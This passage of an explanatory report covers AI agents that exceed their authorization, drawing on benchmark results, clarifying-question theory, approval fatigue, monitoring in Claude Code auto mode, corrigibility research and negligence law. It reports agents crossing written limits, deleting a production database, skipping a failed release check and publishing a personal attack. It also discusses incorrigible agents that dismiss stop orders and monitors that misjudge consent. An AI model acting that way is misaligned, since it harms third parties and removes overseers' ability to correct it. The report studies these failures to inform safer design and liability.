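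The full benchmark also shows that agents cross limits they could have read. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) found the same in security testing, where every model evaluated sometimes broke a written restriction when it had no other way to reach its goal.

Qu and colleagues then compared four agent products running the same three models on the full benchmark. The figures are the percentages of runs in which the agent overstepped.

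| Product | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7 | 11.8 | 12.8 |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4 | 10.0 | 13.1 |
| Codex CLI | 5.4 | 6.6 | 13.5 |
| OpenHands | 1.1 | 0.2 | 4.5 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped about 25 times as often in Claude Code as in OpenHands. Qu and colleagues attribute this to OpenHands asking whether to continue, while the other products let the agent proceed more freely. OpenHands also completed slightly more of the tasks than the others, so its low rates of overstepping didn't come from doing less work.

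Zhang and colleagues report results that make this explanation less certain. They tested a later version of OpenHands and found unauthorized acts in 18.1 percent of its runs, only slightly below the 19.6 percent for Anthropic's agent software. They used different tasks and models, and gave every harness the same tools. OpenHands' large advantage in the earlier study may therefore have depended on the version tested and how the researchers configured it. A company choosing an agent would do better to test the exact setup it plans to use.

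Some of the violations reported in OverEager-Bench are also doubtful. Human reviewers of a sample of 50 runs agreed with 19 of the 25 violations the software had flagged. The other six all came from one type of scenario, in which a faulty rule could report a violation even when there were no files left to check.

### Who decides what was authorized

The headline rates from these benchmarks look comparable because each is the percentage of runs in which an agent overstepped. The table shows each study's range across combinations of model and software.

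| Benchmark | What counts as overstepping | Share of | Range (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuthorizationBench | An act on a list based on a documented case | All runs | 10.5–26.6 |
| UnderspecBench | Changing the wrong object or doing more than necessary | All runs | 27.0–46.3 |
| UnderspecBench | The same | Runs in which the agent acted | 55.8–67.8 |
| OverEager-Bench | Triggering a trap set in advance | All runs, or completed runs for OpenHands | 0.2–27.7 |

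The two rows for UnderspecBench describe the same behavior, yet one range is roughly twice the other. The differences between benchmarks are larger. Ji and colleagues deliberately removed information from most of their prompts, Zhang and colleagues added temptations, and Qu and colleagues built every scenario so that a reckless agent would do worse than a cautious one. The benchmarks also tested different models. The gap between 19.2 percent and 67.8 percent therefore mostly reflects differences between the tests, and is not good evidence that agents became safer between July and October 2026.

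Comparisons within a benchmark are more reliable because the same lists of forbidden acts apply to both sides. For instance, Zhang and colleagues' finding about reasoning effort doesn't depend much on whether each list is exactly right.

The absolute rates depend heavily on those lists. Outside a benchmark, the principal decides what to permit, and a court may later decide what the agent could reasonably have understood. In a benchmark, the researchers decide both before the run begins. They usually base the limits on real incidents, but incidents often become public because the person affected was angry, and a more relaxed person might have accepted the same act.

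Zhang and colleagues' human and AI judges disagreed on three runs. In one, a performer had asked an AI agent to send the dates of some shows to a booking agent. The AI agent also sent each show's venue, city and ticket tier, and a short memo. The human reviewer thought this exceeded the request. The AI judge accepted the additions as context, since the task's list prohibited only sending the full records, which included private set lists and guest lists. A booking agent can hardly use a list of dates without knowing the cities, so the performer had probably permitted sending those, but the ticket tier is harder to justify.

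## What an agent should do when its instructions run out

The performer had mentioned only the dates, so their AI agent had to decide how to handle the ticket tiers. It could have sent only the dates, worked out what a booking agent would need, asked the performer, left a draft for approval, or stopped and explained the problem. An agent has roughly these five options whenever there is a gap in its instructions, and each is sometimes the right one.

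Following instructions literally works best when the person chose the words carefully and knows something the agent doesn't. If a bookkeeper tells an agent to pay $4,210.16 into a particular account, the agent shouldn't round the amount or pick an account that looks more familiar. It fails when the words cover much more than the person meant. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) gives the example of an assistant that deletes every file after a user tells it to "clean up my desktop".

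An agent that infers what its user wants can avoid asking obvious questions, such as which city to book in. This goes wrong when the agent treats its best guess as settled. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who said "cancel my job", meaning a task running on shared computers. The agent chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else.

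A question is most useful when the user can answer it quickly and no one else can. If a user asks an agent to invite Anna and has two colleagues by that name, the agent should ask which one. But a question sent at 3 a.m. doesn't help if the user is asleep and the work is due by morning. And someone who asks an agent to repair a server may not know which of two configuration files is safe to edit.

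A reversible step often gets most of the benefit of an irreversible one while leaving time for a correction. For example, the agent can save an email as a draft instead of sending it, or move a file to the trash instead of permanently deleting it. However, undoing an action doesn't always undo its effects. If a website depends on a file, moving the file takes the site down until someone moves it back. A reversible step may also fail to do what the user wanted. If the user wanted to free up disk space, moving files to the trash doesn't help because they still take up space there.

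Stopping is best when every available action could do serious harm and nobody is there to ask, for example when an invoice arrives with new bank details after the accounts office has closed. In its 2025 text, OpenAI also told its models to default to inaction when two of its highest-ranking rules conflicted. But an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave neither copy usable, and one that stops before a ticket sale closes has in effect decided not to buy.

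### When a question is worth its cost

Human agents sometimes have a legal duty to seek clarification. A simple calculation shows when a question is worthwhile.

Suppose an agent has settled on a reading of its instructions, and the chance that this reading is right is p. Acting on it gains V if it is right and loses L if it is wrong. Without asking, the agent can expect

pV − (1 − p)L.

Asking costs c, which includes the person's time and any delay. Suppose the answer never talks the agent out of a correct reading, and corrects a wrong one with probability q. The agent then gains V whenever it was right or the answer corrected it, and loses L otherwise. It can expect

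pV + (1 − p)[qV − (1 − q)L] − c.

Subtracting the first expression from the second leaves (1 − p)q(V + L) − c, so the agent should ask when

c < (1 − p) · q · (V + L).

The right side is the chance that the question prevents a mistake, multiplied by the difference between the good outcome and the bad one.

Suppose an agent is 99 percent sure which file a user wants deleted. Deleting the right file is worth $10, deleting the wrong one costs $10,000, and asking the user costs $1. If the user, when asked, would catch a mistake 90 percent of the time, asking is worth 0.01 × 0.9 × $10,010, or about $90. The agent should therefore ask, even though it is almost certainly right. It would have to be about 99.99 percent sure before asking was no longer worth $1.

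Suppose the agent is choosing between paragraphs and bullet points for a summary. It is only 70 percent sure which the user prefers. The right format is worth $2, and the wrong one costs 50 cents of annoyance. Even if the user always answers correctly, asking is worth only 0.3 × $2.50, or 75 cents. If a question costs $1, the agent should pick a format without asking. If the user were about to print 200 copies and a mistake would cost $40 instead of 50 cents, the same question would be worth $12.60.

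The rule compares only asking and going ahead, but other options can be better than both. The table gives the expected value of each choice in the deletion example, assuming that a file moved to a recoverable folder costs $5 to restore if the agent was wrong.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Delete without asking | −$90.10 |
| Ask a user who catches 90% of mistakes | −$1.01 |
| Do nothing | $0.00 |
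| Ask a user who catches every mistake | $9.00 |
| Move the file to a recoverable folder | $9.85 |

Asking a fairly careful user is much better than deleting the file, but slightly worse than leaving it alone. Asking is better than doing nothing only if the user catches more than 91 percent of mistakes. Moving the file is better than all three because it reduces L from $10,000 to $5, so the agent no longer needs to ask. This assumes that moving the file is as useful to the user as deleting it.

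### When the agent is too sure

An agent has to estimate p for itself, and small errors in a high estimate matter a great deal. Suppose the agent in the deletion example is 99.99 percent sure it is right, but agents this sure are right only 99 percent of the time. Its estimate of p is less than one percentage point too high, which makes its estimated chance of being wrong 100 times too low. It therefore values the question at 90 cents and doesn't ask.

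An agent can also misjudge L. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database assumed that the volume belonged only to the staging environment. On that assumption, a mistake seemed unlikely to matter, so the agent could have applied a sensible rule to its own estimates and still decided not to ask.

A fixed rule for irreversible actions avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the agent's confidence, though it leads to some unnecessary questions. A checklist may also help an agent notice what it doesn't know. Ji and colleagues built their tests around the action, the object and the environment, which a standard US government model of access control requires for deciding whether to allow a request. An agent told to "delete the old one" can ask itself where it learned which object the user meant. If it guessed from a name, it should be less confident.

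### Approving by reflex

The rule also fails when q is low because people agree to whatever the agent proposes. Claude Code originally asked for approval before every command and file change. In its account of auto mode, Anthropic reported the 93 percent approval rate that Ji and colleagues cite and warned of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention. By August 2026 the rate was 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval prompts switched off.

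A high acceptance rate doesn't by itself show that people aren't reading the proposed commands. If 97 percent of the commands were fine, a perfect reviewer would accept 97 percent of them. Estimating q requires seeing what people do when a command is wrong.

Anthropic paid for a study of 1,053 professional testers, who worked on code in a test environment without knowing which behavior the researchers were measuring. At some point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. They blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 percent once they had seen 50 or more prompts.

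With a q of 13.6 percent, the agent should still ask about the file under the rule, which values the question at about $13.60, against a cost of $1. But the agent would lose $77.49 on average by asking and nothing by leaving the file alone. Approval from someone who approves nearly everything is very weak evidence that an action is safe.

These testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects, so real users may do better. The decline over a session is probably the more general result, and it means that each question makes later ones less valuable. If q falls from 17 to 5 percent over 50 prompts, a later question about the $10,000 file is worth about $5 instead of $17. That $12 loss comes to 24 cents per prompt, on top of the time the prompts took. An agent that weighs each question separately will therefore ask too many.

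The kind of question an agent asks also matters. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. This suggests that people engage more with a few substantial questions than with many small ones, although it isn't a fair test of attention because plans give people more to disagree with. Users also can't answer an open question such as "Which branch do you mean?" by reflex, though answering it takes more effort than clicking "approve".

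With ChatGPT Wallet, an agent needs the user's approval before it pays. OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release*, the Filipino edition of its release notes, introduced the feature in November 2026. The user sees the merchant, the items, the total and the card, then authorizes the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. After many purchases, though, users may approve payments without reading the total.

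Anthropic's own solution was to stop asking the user most of the questions. It introduced auto mode in March 2026 and made it the default for most individual and team users in August. In this mode, a second model checks risky actions before they run. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. If the second model blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code resumes prompting the user.

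Auto mode blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands in the study, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that auto mode would have allowed, so having both review every command, with either able to block it, would have raised the share caught only to 89.6 percent. Among real sessions that Anthropic had flagged for review, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This second comparison is weaker because users choose their mode and may use different ones for different work.

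The checker also has to decide what the user authorized, and this is where it makes most of its mistakes. Anthropic tested an early version on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far, and the checker let 17 percent through. In most of the misses the company examined, the checker had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it could take "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the project's history.

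The check's instructions are deliberately strict. Whatever the agent chooses on its own counts as unauthorized until the user says otherwise, so a request to tidy up branches doesn't permit deleting a batch of them. This allows the agent less than implied authority does in agency law. The strictness makes sense for a safety check because a wrongly blocked action usually means one more attempt. The full system blocked only 0.4 percent of ordinary actions in a sample from Anthropic's employees, partly because it allows routine edits inside a project without checking them.

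Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. This is consistent with the study if the reviewer is not tired, knows the system and has only a few changes to check.

### Why an uncertain agent should accept correction

The asking rule assumes that the agent cares about the principal's gains and losses. Computer scientists have used what they call assistance games to study how to design an agent that cares about them and therefore wants to be corrected.

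*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. The robot has to learn this from what the person says and does. If it watches someone make coffee every morning, it should learn to make coffee for that person, rather than to want coffee for itself. The person also has a reason to teach. A traveler who knows that an agent is watching might choose an aisle seat on a flight where it hardly matters, to show a preference that will be useful later.

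*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) applies this to an agent that a person can switch off. The agent has thought of an action whose value to the person, U, it doesn't know. It can act at once and expect the average of U, or switch itself off and get 0. It can also propose the action and wait. A person who knows U will then let it go ahead if U is positive and switch it off if U is negative, so waiting is worth

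E[max(U, 0)],

where E means the average over everything the agent thinks possible. This is never less than the value of acting or of switching off, because waiting gives the better of the two in each case.

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 70 percent chance that an action would gain the person $50 and a 30 percent chance that it would lose them $100. If the agent acts, the person's expected gain is $35 − $30, or $5. If it waits, the person will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so the expected gain is $35. The off switch is therefore worth $30 to the agent, so the agent has no reason to disable it.

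The $30 is the 30 percent chance of a wrong action multiplied by the $100 that action would lose. The asking rule would also count the missed $50, because an answer can direct the agent to the right action, while an off switch can only stop the wrong one.

This reason to defer disappears when the agent is certain. If it were sure that the action would gain $50, it could expect $50 whether it acted or waited, so even a tiny loss from waiting would make acting the better choice. The reason can also disappear when the person makes mistakes. If the person decided by tossing a coin, waiting would gain $2.50 on average, compared with $5 for acting. A person who approves everything is less of a problem in this model, since waiting is then worth exactly as much as acting, but the off switch no longer protects anybody.

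Uncertainty therefore gives an agent a reason to accept correction only while it is uncertain about the right things. Carey (2018), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructs cases in which an error in the agent's model of what people value removes its incentive to obey a shutdown command. Suppose a shopping agent assumes that its user cares only about price and delivery time. She dislikes how the cheapest and fastest shop treats its workers, so she tells the agent to stop buying there. The order makes no sense under the agent's model. An agent confident in that model could dismiss the order as a mistake, and more evidence about prices and delivery times would only make it more confident.

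That is a serious objection to relying on uncertainty alone for safety. The designers would have to ensure that the agent's model allows for values they haven't thought of, which is much the same problem as writing a complete objective. A separate rule that the agent must stop when told to is cruder, but it works even when the model is wrong.

Obedience also has drawbacks, since people sometimes give orders that don't serve their own purposes. *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that when people aren't perfectly rational, a robot that correctly infers their preferences can do better than one that carries out every order literally. For example, if a traveler always prefers an aisle seat but books the wrong one by mistake on one trip in ten, an obedient agent gets nine of the ten trips right, while an agent that has learned the preference and overrides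 the mistake gets all ten right.

But suppose the traveler instead wants an aisle seat by day and a window seat on overnight flights, and two of the ten trips are overnight. An obedient agent now gets all ten right. An agent whose model doesn't include the time of day will treat both requests for a window seat as mistakes and get only eight right. Milli and colleagues find that a robot that infers people's preferences can do worse than an obedient one if its model leaves out a feature that matters to them. One remedy they study is to have the robot obey at first and check how often its model would have led it to disobey. With the right model, this should be rare when the robot has seen only a few orders, so early disagreement is a sign that the model is missing something. They conclude that robots might sometimes disobey, but should err on the side of obedience.

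In their basic setting, the robot either follows an order or doesn't. An agent with a chat window can also ask the traveler, "You usually take the aisle. Did you want the window this time?" Asking takes a few seconds and corrects a slip without overriding a real preference. It doesn't help if the traveler is unreachable, or if the agent is so confident that it sees no need to ask.

These results show what an ideal assistant would have reason to do, not how current agents work. A language model doesn't keep an explicit list of what its user might value, with a probability for each, and use it to decide when to wait. Developers still have to train a model to behave as the ideal assistant would.

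### Training agents to ask

Ordinary training can discourage models from asking questions. When people compare two replies to a single message, a confident answer often looks more helpful than a question because the rater never sees how the conversation would have continued. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2025) simulated the next turns of each conversation and judged each reply by the outcome. If a user's question had two reasonable readings, asking which one the user meant could then score better than answering only one.

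Models trained this way were about 5 percent better than models trained in the usual way at giving each user the intended answer, and about 3 percent more accurate at deciding whether a question needed clarifying. These gains are modest, and they were measured on factual questions where a wrong answer does little damage.

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) similarly rewards a model for how its replies affect the rest of the conversation. In a study with 201 people, it increased users' satisfaction by 17.6 percent and reduced the time they spent by 10.4 percent. The reduction in time matters more here because it suggests that well-chosen questions can save people more time than they take to answer.

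*Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the asking rule. Its agent estimates how much it would gain from knowing each missing detail of a tool call and weighs this against the burden of another question. It completed 7 to 39 percent more of what ambiguous tasks required than other methods did, while asking 1.5 to 2.7 times fewer questions. When the researchers also used these uncertainty estimates in training, a small model's accuracy rose from 36.5 to 65.2 percent on a test of when to use a tool, ask a follow-up question or admit that it can't help.

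*Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) argues that training agents only to complete tasks is not enough. Its training method also rewards them for asking essential questions and adapting to the user's preferences. On software and research tasks, the trained agents scored 21.6 points higher on average than OpenAI's GPT-5, then a leading model.

Asking good questions may be easier to teach than noticing when to ask. *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that models had trouble telling complete instructions from incomplete ones, but used the answers well when they did ask. In the rule's terms, those models were overestimating p.

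Much of this research also relies on simulated users, which read and answer every question, so an agent trained on them learns to act as if q is high. Real users get tired, and an agent that asks a simulated user the right number of questions may ask a real user too many. A natural next step would be to train agents on simulated users that pay less attention with each question, as Anthropic's testers did.

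### What three developers tell their models

Developers have to turn these ideas into guidance that a model can learn from. OpenAI's current Model Spec dates from October 29, 2026. Its principles for agents first appeared in September 2025, when OpenAI compared an agent to a consultant working under an agreed scope of work, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The agent may act only with the user's explicit or implicit agreement on "permitted actions, subgoals, and costs". It should prefer reversible approaches, minimize disruption and tell the user about anything irreversible.

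This principle is close to actual authority in agency law and has the same weak point. "Implicit agreement" leaves the agent to decide what a user has agreed to without saying so. For example, if Fowler had told Operator to buy the eggs, the principle wouldn't settle whether he had implicitly accepted $7.99 for delivery.

The October revision puts more weight on judgment. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to act well when their instructions don't cover a situation. Mowshowitz describes a long discussion of following both the letter and the spirit of an instruction. If a request is ambiguous, the model should cover the plausible readings where it can. It should check with users when it expects they might not endorse the request on reflection. Otherwise, it should ask for clarification or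 offer a safer alternative as needed.

OpenAI also limits how far a model may infer intent. A model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made". After the warning, the user remains responsible for a mistaken order. The model also may not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden step to another agent. Even when a task looks like a simulation, the model must treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise. Anthropic's models broke into real companies partly because they didn't assume that their actions had real effects.

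OpenAI, by contrast, loosened the principle of controlling side effects. It used to be a root-level rule, which only OpenAI could change, and is now a user-level default, which a user can explicitly waive. Mowshowitz regrets this, although he reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus saw no practical difference, given what users could already do. The change gives users more control over their own work, but side effects often fall on other people, such as the owner of a job on a shared computer. The user can't consent for these people, who have to rely on OpenAI's other rules against causing harm.

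OpenAI's approach makes it fairly clear to users and businesses who can change what. It gives up some protection against hasty users, and its more detailed guidance still relies on the model to recognize when a request is ambiguous.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude generally favors good judgment over strict rules. Askell and colleagues argue that rules can't anticipate every situation and lead to bad results when a model follows them rigidly where they don't serve their purpose. They also argue that training a model on a narrow rule can change its behavior more broadly. If Anthropic taught Claude always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this didn't help the person, Claude might learn that protecting itself matters more than meeting people's needs. Askell and colleagues accept that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot and are harder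 to argue a model out of, and they keep a short list of absolute prohibitions for the most dangerous cases.

On long tasks, waiting for a person can waste a lot of time, so the constitution encourages Claude to find a way to ask its question while it keeps working, or to make its choices clear and easy to reverse. A pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action. The asking rule gives the same result, because L is highest just before the deletion. If Claude can't see a way to do a task within its limits, it should report this rather than subvert a safeguard.

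An agent with good judgment would handle far more gaps this way than any list of rules could cover. But Anthropic gives up predictability, and the approach works only as well as the agent's judgment. In its products, Anthropic therefore backs up judgment with rules where a mistake would be hard to reverse. In auto mode, for example, an outside checker reviews Claude's actions, and the list of things it should never approve includes sending code or secrets to an external service. A user who wants this done has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

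Microsoft published a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* on September 14, 2026, for the models it builds itself. Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026) reports that the 37-page draft is due to guide models in 2027 and beyond. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) adds that it ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down and fail a task rather than work around the rules.

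This rule is attractive because it removes a common excuse for bypassing checks. In one incident in Anthropic's log, an agent tried to release software, failed a preliminary check, and tried again with an option that skips the check. An agent weighing the pros and cons might conclude that the check was faulty and use that to justify skipping it. Under Microsoft's rule, it would have to report the failure, whatever it thought of the check. People can also test fairly easily whether an agent follows the rule, by putting a barrier in its way and seeing whether it stops.

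An agent that stops at barriers will leave some work unfinished, including cases where the barrier is faulty and the user would have told the agent to ignore it. This could be expensive if a website is down at 3 a.m. and nobody is answering. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so nobody knows how often its models would fail tasks unnecessarily or how reliably they would obey.

The rule also works much better for written limits than for gaps. If a user asks an agent to clean up old branches and no rule mentions deletion, the agent can delete the wrong ones without working around any limit. It still has to recognize that the request is unclear and that someone else may be using the branches.

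## The duty of care and whose conduct it judges

If an agent deletes a branch of code that the user's colleague was still using, the colleague loses work without ever having instructed the agent. The user's intent then helps little in deciding whether anyone owes the colleague compensation. A court would usually ask whether someone had failed to take reasonable care.

### Three uses of "reasonable"

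Suppose a woman asks an assistant to get rid of the old refrigerator in her third-floor apartment and doesn't mention paying anyone. Under the rules on implied authority, he may hire a removal firm at her expense if a reasonable person in his position would infer that she wanted him to. Here, the reasonable-person test helps determine what she permitted.

The assistant also owes her a duty of care in how he does the job. Section 8.08 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency requires the care, competence and diligence that agents normally exercise in similar circumstances. A business law textbook from Lumen Learning gives an older version of the rule, under which the agent "may not lawfully do a sloppy job". The assistant would breach this duty if he hired a firm without checking that it could manage the stairs, and it wrecked her floor. The standard is higher for an agent with special skills.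 An assistant who used to repair refrigerators should know to drain this one first, and an assistant who only claims to have that expertise is held to the same standard.

Negligence law protects people outside the relationship. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, quote the American Law Institute's summary of the rule, which is that people must ordinarily exercise reasonable care when their conduct creates a risk of physical harm. If the assistant lowers the refrigerator from the window and drops it on a parked car, the car's owner can sue him.

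The same act can be reasonable in one of these senses and not in another. Suppose the woman tells the assistant to push the refrigerator out of the window because she doesn't care if it breaks. If he does, he has read her correctly. He also hasn't breached his duty of care to her, because §8.08 lets a principal agree to less care. But she can't agree to less care on behalf of the car's owner.

Negligence law also protects people and property more fully than it protects money. American courts often reject negligence claims from strangers who suffered only financial loss, and they disagree about whether deleted data counts as damaged property. The colleague who lost a branch of code may therefore have a weaker claim than the owner of the dented car.

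How careful an agent should be with its principal's interests depends partly on the principal's attitude to risk. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes two people, Nate and Kate, who both value dinner at a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as dinner at a mediocre one. The fashionable restaurant doesn't take reservations, and both think they have a 50 percent chance of getting in. Nate takes the chance, and Kate books the mediocre restaurant. An agent that always gambled would suit Nate but not Kate. Adopting the principal's attitude to risk makes sense when only the principal stands to lose, but that attitude doesn't make losses to other people acceptable.

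### How much care is enough

The best-known answer comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), decided by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York. In January 1944, a barge called the Anna C was moored at a Manhattan pier with a cargo of flour. Two men from a tug adjusted the lines holding it and five other barges, then let go of another line that was in the tug's way. The six barges drifted off, and a tanker's propeller made a hole in the Anna C. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but its attendant had left the evening before, so nobody noticed the leak and it sank.

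Judge Learned Hand wrote that a barge owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who leaves out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L.

The court held that the Anna C should have had an attendant aboard during daylight working hours, unless he had an excuse for being away. The harbor was crowded, and wartime haste made careless handling likely. But Hand added that the barge "must not be the bargee's prison", so the owner didn't need someone aboard at every moment.

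The formula resembles the rule for when an agent should ask a question, but it counts other people's losses as well as the principal's. P × L has to mean the loss the precaution would prevent, since few precautions work every time.

Suppose a hosting company's agent deletes 10,000 storage volumes a year. One deletion in 2,000 removes the wrong volume and costs the people whose data it held $40,000, so the expected loss is $200,000 a year. A confirmation step that names the volume and asks the user to approve would cost $20,000 a year in programming and users' time. If users catch 60 percent of the mistakes, the step prevents $120,000 in losses, and leaving it out is negligent. If they approve by reflex and catch only 5 percent, as Anthropic's testers did late in their sessions, the step prevents $10,000, which is less than it costs, so leaving it out isn't negligent under the formula.

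The company could instead keep deleted volumes for two days so users can restore them. Suppose this costs $30,000 a year and avoids 95 percent of the losses. Suppose also, for the table, that users catch 60 percent of mistakes when asked to confirm.

| Precaution | Yearly cost | Remaining loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Confirmation | $20,000 | $80,000 | $100,000 |
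| Undo period | $30,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| Both | $50,000 | $4,000 | $54,000 |

A company with neither a confirmation step nor an undo period is negligent for not having a confirmation step. But once it has an undo period, adding a confirmation step would cost $20,000 and prevent only another $6,000 in losses. A court that asked only whether the agent had sought confirmation could therefore blame a company that had chosen the better safeguard.

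Hand had no such figures, and courts rarely have them. He offered the algebra only to make the idea clearer. But a developer can estimate P better than a barge owner could, because it can run the same deletion task thousands of times in a test environment. The developer would struggle to argue that it couldn't have known how often its agent picked the wrong volume.

### When everybody is careless

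A developer might reply that its competitors don't use confirmation steps or undo periods either. Hand addressed a similar defense in the Second Circuit's *The T. J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Norfolk to New York when two of the barges sank in a gale off New Jersey. Radio forecasts would have warned the tugs in time to shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater, as four other tows did. But the only radios on board were the crews' own, and they didn't work. The court held the tugs liable.

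In Whitney's extract of *The T.J. Hooper*, prepared for an economics course, Hand accepts that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence. But he adds that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, so courts must decide what care requires. A suitable radio was cheap, fairly reliable and good protection for the barges.

Hand found no general custom either way, because one company equipped its tugs with radios and the others left it to their crews. He needed to decide only that the company with radios was right and the others too slack. The case is nonetheless often cited as one in which the whole industry was careless. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025), for example, says it was common practice for tugs not to carry a radio.

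A published standard is good evidence that a precaution exists and that informed people think it worthwhile, but a court can still find that the precaution costs too much or doesn't go far enough. Kierans and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the case when they conclude that voluntary AI standards, such as the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, already carry legal force through negligence law.

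The narrower version of the case fits AI agents well, because some developers have safeguards that others lack. When an agent deleted PocketOS's database, Railway already let users undo deletions made on its website but not those made through its API. A claimant could argue that Railway had recognized the need for this safeguard but left it out of the API. Railway could reply that programmers expect API commands to take effect at once, or rely on the terms of its contract with PocketOS.

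### The user who chose the agent

In the tug cases, people made the careless choices. When software picks the wrong volume, a court has to either examine the conduct of someone whose earlier actions led to that choice or find a way to judge what the software did.

The user is the most obvious candidate for the duty of care because they chose the agent and gave it the task. Gabison and Xian apply two existing grounds of liability to users. Negligent selection means failing to take reasonable care in choosing an agent, with the result that someone else is harmed. Negligent supervision means failing to take reasonable care in training or watching it. They suggest that if an AI agent hands work to other AI agents, the user's responsibility for that choice is more likely to fall under supervision than selection. Riskier tasks need more supervision, so an agent that designs a public library and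 orders the building materials needs more than one that books a vacation.

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes an incident from February 2026 that looks like poor supervision. An AI coding agent reportedly published a personal attack on a software maintainer after its proposed code change was rejected. The agent's operator had let it find bugs, respond to comments and write a blog, and didn't review the post before it went out. Reading a blog post takes a few minutes, a small burden compared with the damage to someone's reputation.

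Negligent selection is harder to apply to ordinary users. A company hiring a driver can check a license and call a former employer, but someone choosing a shopping agent can't inspect the model or run thousands of tests. A user would probably meet the duty of care by choosing a well-known product and giving it no more access than it needs. Gabison and Xian report the economic argument for placing liability on whoever can avoid an accident most cheaply, and that often won't be the user.

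A principal can also be liable without having been careless. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit within the scope of their employment. An employee falls outside that scope when following an independent course of conduct that isn't meant to serve the employer at all. An employer can therefore be liable for acts that exceed the employee's authority. If a delivery driver breaks a company rule against speeding to arrive on time and hits someone, the company usually has to pay. An employer can also be liable when an employee uses discretion. In *Carroll Towing*, one of the two men who adjusted the lines had no instructions about them and used his own judgment, and his employer was still liable for his mistake.

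If courts treated AI agents as employees, users would have to pay for most of their agents' careless acts, including unauthorized ones. But an employer has the right to control how an employee works. Yao argues that a user who names only a goal and leaves the methods to the agent is more like a customer hiring an independent contractor, who generally isn't liable for the contractor's negligence. The comparison seems fair for someone who asks an agent to book a trip, but it fits less well when a company writes hundreds of lines of instructions for its agent and can read every command.

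### The business that puts the agent to work

A business that offers an agent to its customers chooses the software, profits from it and decides what the customers see. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a case about the airline's chatbot, the Civil Resolution Tribunal based its decision on a duty of care that the airline owed because it was selling a service to a consumer.

Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that travelers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but a page it linked to ruled out applications after travel. Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the right information there. The tribunal saw no reason customers should have to check one part of a website against another, and awarded C$650.88 in damages. Because the claim was for negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt could recover his financial loss even though the bad advice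 hadn't damaged any property.

The decision gives little guidance on what precautions would have been enough. Air Canada provided no information about the nature of its chatbot, and the tribunal found a lack of reasonable care without identifying a test or safeguard that the airline should have used. Gabison and Xian warn that a court might do something similar with complex systems of agents, deciding that the harm "speaks for itself" and inferring carelessness from it. The defendant would then be liable for nearly every accident, whatever the official standard. *Moffatt* was also a small claim argued by a customer and an airline employee, without lawyers, so other courts may not give it much weight.

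Even so, the result seems right, because Air Canada would have struggled to avoid paying if an employee had given the same wrong answer. Ayres and Balkin argue more generally that people shouldn't get a reduced duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one. Otherwise, a business could cut both its wages and its liability, and its customers would bear the losses.

### The developer

The developer can often prevent harm with the least effort, since one change to a model or its tools protects every user. Ayres and Balkin argue that designers of language models that invent crimes and attribute them to real people should have to choose training material carefully, filter harmful output, test for risks, keep updating the system and warn users, though a warning alone wouldn't excuse a careless design.

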